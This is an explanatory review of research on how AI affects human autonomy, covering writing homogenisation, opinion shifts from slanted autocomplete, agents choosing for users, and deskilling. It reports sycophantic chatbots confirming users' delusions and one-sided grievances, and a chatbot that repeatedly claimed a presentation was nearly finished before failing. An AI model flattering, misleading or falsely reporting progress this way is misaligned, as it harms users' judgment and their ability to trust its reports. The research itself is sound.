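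Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 writers, some of whom could use gpt-4o-mini. Heavy users said more often than lighter users that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But the writers chose how much to rely on the model, so these two groups weren't randomly assigned.

### Indian and American writers

If writers all move towards a common style, it matters whose style it is. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some people in each country to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

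The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had shifted more, the researchers compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. The suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unassisted writing (effect size 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians' (0.12). The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations, although the texts come from only 118 people, so these results are less certain than they look.

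A second test supports them. The researchers trained one program to tell which of the two countries an unassisted text came from, and another to do the same for AI-assisted texts. The first was 90.6% accurate and the second 83.5%. For the emails, which don't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Each program was trained on the kind of text it had to classify, so this is stronger evidence that differences were lost than the test by Sourati and colleagues, who trained programs only on original texts. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

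Some of the change was in content. One Indian participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, with AI suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations". Descriptions of biryani went from the Malabar style, with nutmeg and date chutney, to "rich flavors and spices". The model always suggested Christmas first as a festival, but this hardly changed people's choices. Christmas was the favourite of 12.5% of Indian participants without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

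Indian participants also used a wider range of words in each text when they wrote with AI, which eliminated the difference in vocabulary range between them and the Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but this is true only in the sense that Indians needed more help from AI to save at least as much time. Suggestions cut Indians' average writing time by 35% and Americans' by 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. AI supplied about 53% of Indians' text, compared with 42% of Americans', and Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. They also had to correct suggestions somewhat more often.

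### AI-favoured words in the news

Researchers have also looked beyond AI-assisted texts for changes in the language people read and speak every day. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists'. In 100,000 English sentences, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists in 16. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words most typical of the model in 24 of the 34 languages.

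Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of words that the model and journalists used about equally often fell by 4.5%. Use of the overused words rose by 25.5% in English but fell by a third in Persian.

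The news sites in the collection vary from year to year, which may explain some of these changes. Many of the words had also been rising slowly before 2022, so ChatGPT may have sped up a trend rather than started it. The results also depend on the choice of model, since the words typical of Gemini were quite different from those typical of GPT. Juzek makes no strong claim about cause and notes that the results don't show languages becoming more similar overall.

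It is also hard to tell from written text whether people have changed their vocabulary. Suppose journalists use a word in 1% of their articles and a chatbot uses it in 11%. If the chatbot starts writing 5% of all articles, the word will appear in 1.5% of them, a rise of half, even though journalists use it no more often than before. This problem arises in real data. Estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) suggest that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a medical database.

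### Words people say without help

Unscripted speech is a better test because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They compared the years before and after 2022, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while words with similar meanings barely changed.

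Individually, only five of the twenty words became significantly more common, and one of those was "align", which people may have used more because they were discussing AI alignment. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Delve", the best-known ChatGPT word, went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, a change that could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues left open whether AI had caused the overall increase.

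Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They first found the pattern in 360,445 academic talks, but speakers often script those, so the current version of the paper relies on 737,083 hours of podcasts, after a program had filtered out episodes that sounded scripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how common it would have become without ChatGPT. They did this with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

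In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was around 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample from all categories, while sports podcasts had a slight fall. Use of 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most also rose. When the researchers tested earlier, false release dates, they found no similar acceleration, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation. The speakers may not have used ChatGPT themselves, though, since they could have picked up the words from articles or colleagues.

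An experiment by the same researchers shows that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough to change which words people use. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, for instance "mug" or "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. Participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary. Random assignment makes this good evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words without realizing it. But the effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, and the experiment didn't test whether it lasted until the next day.

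The use of "delve" in podcasts began to fall in mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it eventually dropped to 15% below the estimate. By then people were talking about the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of GPT used it less. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, investigates how writers change the language by avoiding such words. AI influences human language through this avoidance too, which narrows vocabulary more directly than imitation does because the writer gives up a word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

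New words can add to a speaker's vocabulary without replacing old ones, as when someone who says "careful" also starts saying "meticulous". Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often spread in speech, but the words it tends not to use did not become rarer. To show that speech is narrowing, researchers would have to measure how much speakers differ from one another, as Sourati and colleagues did for writing. None of these studies of speech did so.

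### Standard English and second-language writers

Long before chatbots, printing helped standardise written language, and schools, copy editors and style guides made people write more alike. Some of these influences had already shaped much of the writing that AI now flattens. Without a chatbot, a researcher in Jakarta who submits a paper to an English-language journal may have to pay an editor or face rejection, rather than see it published in her own distinctive English.

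*Language, economic and gender disparities* reports a survey of 908 environmental scientists. Women from low-income countries who were not native English speakers published up to 70% fewer papers in English than male native speakers from high-income countries. That comparison combines disadvantages of language, gender and national income, so AI help with English could remove only part of the gap.

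Scientists who face a language barrier seem to be the keenest users of AI. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found larger increases in AI-assisted writing in countries with lower English proficiency. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025), a study of more than one million authors, found that AI had brought the lexical diversity of native and non-native writers closer together. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found the strongest convergence in papers by teams based in a single country with a language distant from English.

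The same fall in variance can therefore reflect a loss of diversity or the narrowing of an unfair gap. Some of the decline that Sourati and colleagues found in computer science abstracts may come from second-language authors catching up. That would be mostly good news, since people read abstracts for the results and rarely for the author's voice. The loss of detail from a description of Diwali is different, because those details were what the writer had to tell.

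Being able to publish also doesn't guarantee being read. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) links the adoption of AI to a large increase in researchers' output, but if everyone publishes more, each paper may get less attention. Second-language writers may also have to choose between sounding foreign and sounding like a chatbot. They now face suspicion of using AI even when they haven't, because AI detectors disproportionately flag their own writing as machine-made.

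Critics can also reply that earlier standards left more room for variety. Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English each developed their own norms, while a handful of companies now supply writing help to all three countries. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), scholars of the world's varieties of English object that current models reproduce mainly standard American English, though one of them describes a "standardisation paradox" in which English becomes more uniform and more varied at once. AI tools could eventually support many varieties, but the scholars think developers would need to design them with linguists and the communities that speak those varieties.

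### From words to thought

Sourati and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that a narrower language could narrow thought, and quote George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a government removes words from the language for that purpose. Their data don't test this. For language to narrow thought in this way, people would have to lose ways of expressing themselves even when they write or speak without AI, and then find some thoughts harder to have. The rewriting experiments provide evidence of such a loss only in edited text. The podcast studies show people gaining words, and no study here measures the effect on thinking.

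Small changes in wording are especially weak evidence that people's thinking has changed. A participant who says "mug" after the chatbot did still sees the same object and could say "cup" a moment later. A speaker who says "delve into" instead of "explore" has probably not changed their mind about anything. Larger changes may matter more. Someone who regularly describes their own festival in phrases that would fit any holiday may come to pay less attention to what makes it distinctive, but researchers would have to follow people for years to find out. Experiments on whether writing with AI shifts people's opinions test effects on thought more directly than word counts can.

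AI-written text can also affect decisions without changing how anyone thinks. By one analysis, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human-written ones did, and that their scores were one point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap. But to the extent that AI causes the gap, it affects which papers the conference accepts, even if reviewers working alone would still judge them as they did before.

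## Whether people's opinions and choices remain their own

Short-term experiments have shown that AI agents choosing on a person's behalf tend to pick different things than that person would, and that people who write with a slanted AI assistant come to agree with it somewhat more. How often AI distorts people's beliefs and decisions in ordinary use is much less certain, and many regular users think it has given them more control over their lives.

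### What an agent chooses

A chatbot that recommends a restaurant leaves the decision to the user, but an AI agent can book a table itself. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared the choices of such agents with people's own. They measured distinctiveness (how rarely other people make the same choices as a given person) and diversity (how widely one person's choices vary).

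Their first study used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012 and let users share their profiles with researchers. For each of 1,000 American users, the researchers took 100 pages the user had followed, such as those of musicians and brands, and sorted them into 50 pairs. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair, once as a generic agent with no information about the user and once as a personalised agent given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description based on their status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

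Both agents favoured popular pages. The loss of distinctiveness had an effect size of 0.21 for the generic agent and only 0.08 for the personalised one, but the personalised agent drew its picks from a narrower range of topics (a fall of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent). These effects are small, perhaps because the users already liked every page on offer. The baseline is also a random half of each user's favourites rather than the user's own picks, and someone who followed both Beyoncé and a page called "Grilling Out" might have preferred the more popular one too.

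The second study compared agents with real choices. Matz and colleagues had 348 people choose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items. To measure how evenly the choices were spread across genres, the researchers used a standard formula called normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) / log₂ k

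Here each p is the share of choices in one genre and k is the number of genres. Twelve films spread evenly across six genres score 1. Seven dramas and one film from each of the other five genres score 0.75, while six action films and six comedies score 0.39. The researchers also used an embedding model to measure how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed.

The table shows how many standard deviations each agent's choices were above or below people's own. Some personalised agents received a summary of the participant's past ChatGPT conversations. Others received the list of items the participant had just chosen and had to add new ones.

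| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Summary of past chats | All at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Summary of past chats | One at a time | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| The person's own choices | All at once | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
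| The person's own choices | One at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Personalisation therefore corrected the strong pull towards popular titles, and in most versions the agent's choices were even less mainstream than the person's own. But it did not protect the person's individual range. That range narrowed most when an agent knew the person's earlier choices and picked one item at a time, adding each pick to the record it used for the next. Of the six versions, this is probably the closest to how an agent would work in daily life, choosing one film tonight and another next week.

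An example in Salon (2025) helps explain the loss of variety. ChatGPT had to choose 100 ice creams for someone who picked Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and divided the rest evenly between three other flavours. It chose Nutty Coconut all 100 times. This is the best strategy for predicting each choice, because it is right 70% of the time. An agent that copied the person's habits, choosing the favourite 70% of the time and each other flavour 10%, would match only 52% of their choices (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). So an agent can remove all the variety from someone's choices and still predict them better than one that copies their habits.

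Distinctive individual choices also do not necessarily add up to collective diversity. If agents sent ten people to the same obscure film, all ten would score as distinctive despite watching the same thing. People who made unusual choices themselves were generally no more likely to get unusual choices from a personalised agent, except when the agent had a record of their choices from the same catalogue. An agent may therefore give someone niche podcasts because they fit its summary of that person, not because the person likes to be different.

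These losses seem to come from handing over the decision, not from AI advice itself. When participants could browse all 150 items and choose for themselves, their choices were almost equally distinctive and varied whether GPT-5.2 had sorted the catalogue by general appeal, sorted it by their supposed taste, or the order was random. People often do something in between, such as asking for three suggestions and taking one, but Matz and colleagues did not test this. They also did not measure whether people would have endorsed the agents' picks, so their results concern variety more than autonomy.

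### Opinions that shift while people write

A shift in opinion is much harder to notice than an agent's choice of film. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

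People who saw the model's suggestions were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. The shift was largest among those who spent the least time on the post, so some may have gone along with the model just to finish quickly. But people who took four to six minutes to write roughly five sentences also shifted toward the model's side (effect size 0.34), and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

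A later survey question showed a smaller shift in people's own views. Of those who had written with the favourable model, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 30% of participants said the model's suggestions were unbalanced when these went against their own view, and only 10% did when the suggestions matched it.

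The experiment used an early model and covered a single topic on which many people have no firm view. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to supporting testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point could mean, for example, that half the group moved from "neutral" to "somewhat in favour" and the other half did not move.

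Another group in that experiment read the model's arguments as a list before writing without assistance. The list had less effect than the live suggestions, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Roughly 30% of the people with the writing assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind while they are looking for something to say. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

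In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

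People who had been told of the bias shifted their opinions as much as those who had not. This matters for authenticity because a common reply to worries about AI influence is that adults can allow for a biased source, as they do when they read a newspaper whose politics they know. A warning beside each suggestion as people write might work better, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team is interested in trying this.

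Not every change of opinion is a loss of authenticity. People have always changed their minds while writing, and a good suggestion can remind someone of an argument they would accept on reflection. These experiments are troubling because someone else chose the direction in advance and hid it. Because the direction was chosen, the experiments also can't show how much ordinary assistants affect opinions. A commercial model may lean one way on fracking and the other way on school tests, or follow whatever the writer has already said. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Mor Naaman, a co-author of both studies, as saying that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That would require a great many voters to use tools with the same slant, and the shift in their opinions to last until polling day and change their votes. Neither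 study followed people long enough to find out whether the shift lasts.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot that gives personal advice usually hears only one side of a quarrel. If a man writes that he walked out of his mother's birthday party because his sister ruined it, the chatbot can't ask the sister, and a sycophantic one will tell him he was right to leave. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the effect of such replies on real conflicts in people's lives. People who interacted with sycophantic models became less willing to repair the relationship, according to the summary in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

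Unlike in the writing experiments, the chatbot can influence users without having an opinion of its own, by strengthening the one they already hold. This influence may be even harder to notice because the conclusion feels familiar. It also affects a second person, who never used the chatbot and may be waiting for an apology. But being less willing to make up is not always a mistake, since some people apologise too readily and some relationships are better left alone. Calling the effect a distortion in a particular case requires knowing what happened between the two people, or at least what the user would have decided after hearing a fairer account.

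### Three kinds of situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations for three kinds of situational disempowerment: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into the view that jobs outweigh wildlife when they don't believe it, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. The researchers count losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see a situation accurately, or to judge or act in line with their values.

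Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most doctors don't. The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred.

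| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot supports false or doubtful beliefs | It confirms a delusion or gives the user fabricated information | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong | The user relies on it for moral judgments in general | None found |
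| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user hands over many of them, in several areas of life | 0.018% |

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute mental health crisis.

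To show what a low rate means at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

That would be 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion. This estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users, so it could be too high or too low.

The study also examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how many people were involved. If severe cases occurred at random, about 43% of people who have two conversations a day (730 a year) would have at least one severe case each year. In practice, these cases are probably concentrated among a much smaller number of people who repeatedly return to the same subject.

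The risk depends heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the sample. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds. But it suggests that an overall average is a poor guide to the risk for people who use a chatbot mainly for personal advice. A service used less for programming and more for personal advice than Claude could have a higher average even if its answers were just as good.

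Reality distortion came more often from the chatbot agreeing with users than from it making things up. Users said they were being watched or persecuted, or had a divine mission, and the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED". They then built on the reply and came back for more, so most of these conversations escalated. In the value-judgment cases, the chatbot typically judged people based only on the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the action cases, it often wrote complete messages for the user to send to a romantic interest, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait first. Users seldom pushed back in all three kinds of case, and most had asked for the judgment or the message.

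### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic used its own models to screen and rate the 1.5 million private conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those the human rated "severe".

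Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimates. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would make up 0.05% of conversations, about two thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion. The first filter probably also missed some real cases, since it lost roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe ones in its test. Sharma and colleagues say the results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

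Even a perfect reader would make some errors. A woman who writes that her manager is reading her private messages may be deluded or right, and the reader often can't tell which from the transcript. The chatbot often can't tell either, but it can at least say that it doesn't know.

Anthropic also has a stake in the result. Two of the four authors worked there, and the study used the company's models to rate conversations with its own models, so Opus may have missed faults that it shares with the other Claude models. Outside researchers can't check the conversations, but they can apply the team's published rating instructions to other companies' chatbots. Anthropic has an interest in a low number, but the other two authors may have the opposite interest, since they had also co-written "Gradual Disempowerment", which warns of a much larger loss of human influence. Anthropic also published the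 finding on user approval, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted only to reassure people.

There is less evidence of actual harm than of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements in which users regretted following advice or described acting on a false belief. Some people had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then told it "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of these still believed what the chatbot had confirmed. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to say so, and people who are deceived don't know it. This is reasonable for regret but less certain for false beliefs, because the rater has to judge both that the belief is false and that the chatbot helped to cause it.

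For value judgments and actions, the potential for disempowerment may not indicate harm. Having a chatbot write a letter to an estranged brother counts towards it, whether the sender finds the letter false or feels it finally says what they could never put into words. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself disempowering. Their figures for these two kinds are best read as measuring how often someone's own judgment had little part in the outcome.

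### User approval and the rise during 2025

The researchers rated on the same scale more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed where there were signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, partly because the researchers had identified many of these cases by the user's regret. When users had taken on a false belief, approval stayed above average. Ratings can therefore reflect users' regret about a message but not their delusions, and a company that trained a model only to win approval would have no signal that the model should stop confirming those delusions.

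Companies train models on more than users' thumbs-up ratings. They also use preference models, which score possible answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than users' ratings alone would suggest, but it didn't protect users either.

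In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, though the rate stayed below 10% of conversations. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. But the increase continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone would more likely cause a sudden jump. Users also raised risky subjects more often, but this explains only part of the change because the rate also rose within those subjects.

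A change in who gives feedback, and why, could produce the same trend. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 60 are complaints about broken code and four of the other 40 have disempowerment potential, a rate of 4%. If the model gets better at programming and the complaints fall to 20, the same four conversations make up 6.7% of the remaining 60. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but not yet evidence that chatbots have become more harmful.

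### Feeling more capable

Interviews with users give a much more favourable impression. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Nearly all used a chatbot every day, most often ChatGPT. Participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the research through its Jigsaw unit.

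Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Some gains were practical, such as when a man photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed. Other gains involved thinking clearly, managing emotions or dealing with other people. Charmaine, in Singapore, said AI had helped her speak better at work, which she thought had earned her more respect and higher pay. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask the specialists. After using a chatbot, he felt able to judge whether they knew what they were doing.

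People cared more about these gains than about errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Sharma and colleagues' method might well have flagged the conversations that Rhonda valued most. A chatbot that tells someone her religious leaders are abusive is making a moral judgment about people it has never met. That judgment could restore a freedom she had lost if it was right, or cut her off from her community if it was wrong. She might not be able to tell the difference during the conversation, and she might be grateful either way. High rates of flagged conversations and satisfied users can therefore occur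 together, and neither rate measures how often the advice was good.

Gratitude is also weak evidence because people may not notice when a chatbot has influenced or misled them. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, most participants found the slanted assistant balanced, and few of those whose views differed from its slant thought it had influenced them. In the Claude data, people who had taken on false beliefs gave above-average ratings. We would expect people to feel clarity after good advice, but also after talking to a chatbot that removed all their doubts.

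Many participants feared becoming dependent on AI. Travis, who was glad of its help with data analysis at work, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Most participants were also sceptical about AI's effects on society, which they felt unable to influence. The participants still planned to carry on as before. This looks more like a considered trade-off than the contentment of Elster's fox, although they had to guess at the harm, while the benefit was immediate.

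The study recruited people who had already made AI part of their daily lives, so it probably left out those who had tried a chatbot, felt worse for it and stopped. It also records what people believe caused their success. Charmaine might have been promoted anyway, and Beacock and colleagues say their method can't establish causes. They warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may bring confidence now but reduce ability later.

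The participants in their study who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. Angela was working several jobs, had lost a parent and felt cut off from her family and friends. She called a chatbot her adviser and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her to leave her partner. Nathan, a teacher with many friends, used AI for paperwork and gained little besides time. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability in Claude conversations went with higher rates of disempowerment potential and of actual harm. The people who feel most empowered may therefore include many of those at greatest risk. They may also have the most to gain, since people like Angela have few other places to turn.

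Confidence in one's own judgment also seemed to matter. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT. She came to believe that whatever it produced was better than anything she could write, and she grew more dependent on outside approval. For Teddy, a salesman, AI was an extra option. When his chatbot got stuck, he switched to another and thought no more about it.

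Controlled trials can compare how people feel about AI's help with its results, and early ones are not encouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025 that followed people through sustained use of AI, and neither found a clear lasting benefit to well-being. In one, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that people readily acted on a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better for it. Well-being differs from agency, however, since someone who leaves a bad job on a chatbot's advice may be more anxious for a year and still be living more as they want to.

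A better test would follow particular decisions. Researchers could ask people what they want, then randomly choose who may consult a chatbot. Six months later, they could ask participants what they did and whether they stand by it, and ask someone who knows each participant well what they think of the decision. If people with the chatbot had done what they set out to do more often than those without, or could explain in their own words why they had changed their minds, Beacock's participants would have good reason for their confidence. Koh would probably pass this test, because he can take his new questions into the clinic without the chatbot. The result is less certain for someone who still needs a script for every message to their partner.

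## Whether reliance on AI weakens the abilities that self-direction needs

In most short experiments, people who let AI do a task for them learn less and do worse when they later work without it. Those who use it for hints or explanations mostly avoid this loss, and some learn more than they would have alone. There is much less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have. Researchers have hardly studied how AI affects people's ability to weigh the reasons for and against a choice, which is the ability that matters most for directing one's own life.

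### From handing over a task to losing the ability

The worry about deskilling depends on four steps. A person hands a task to AI, practises it less, becomes worse at it, and eventually can't do it alone or tell whether the AI has done it well. Someone who has a chatbot compare every phone contract reads fewer contracts, gets slower at finding hidden charges, and in the end doesn't notice when the chatbot misses one. No step is certain to lead to the next. People may spend the saved time practising something harder, and some abilities, such as riding a bicycle, survive years without practice.

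There is good evidence that AI use leads students to practise less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online learning programme run by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems solved on an interactive graph, which are harder to give to a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (about age ten).

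Less study time doesn't always mean less learning, since a clear explanation can save an hour of confusion. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude from placement tests that these students did learn less. But nobody randomly assigned the students to use AI, so experiments are needed to show how AI affects ability.

### What students and programmers learn

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether handing a task to AI lowers a person's own ability. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a high school in Türkiye practised maths in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had no AI. All of them then took a test without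 AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports how the chatbot groups did compared with the students who had no AI.

| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Guided tutor | 127% more | No difference |

These are relative changes. If students without AI solved 30 of 100 practice problems, those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved 44 and those with the tutor 68. If the students without AI then scored 60 on the test, those who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot would have scored 50 and those who had practiced with the tutor 60.

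Students who used the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as students working alone but learned no more. Success on practice problems with AI is therefore a poor sign of learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. The trial took place at one school and used a 2023 model, but its large sample makes it one of the better tests of what happens when students can get answers on demand.

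A newer experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found the opposite. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with access to AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they said they enjoyed learning more than the other students did.

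The two results are easier to reconcile if people mainly lose practice in whatever they hand over. In maths, solving problems is the skill being tested. A student learning about a new topic may gain more from an extra half hour of reading than from polishing paragraphs, but might still miss out on practice in writing.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something new at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. On a later quiz without AI, the group with the assistant scored about 50% and the other group about 65%, an effect size of 0.74. The paper and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, put the gap at 17%, but the reported difference of 4.15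 points out of 27 is about 15%.

The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The median programmer in the AI group ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three in the group without AI. Fixing their own errors probably helped the group without AI learn, since the gap between the groups' scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

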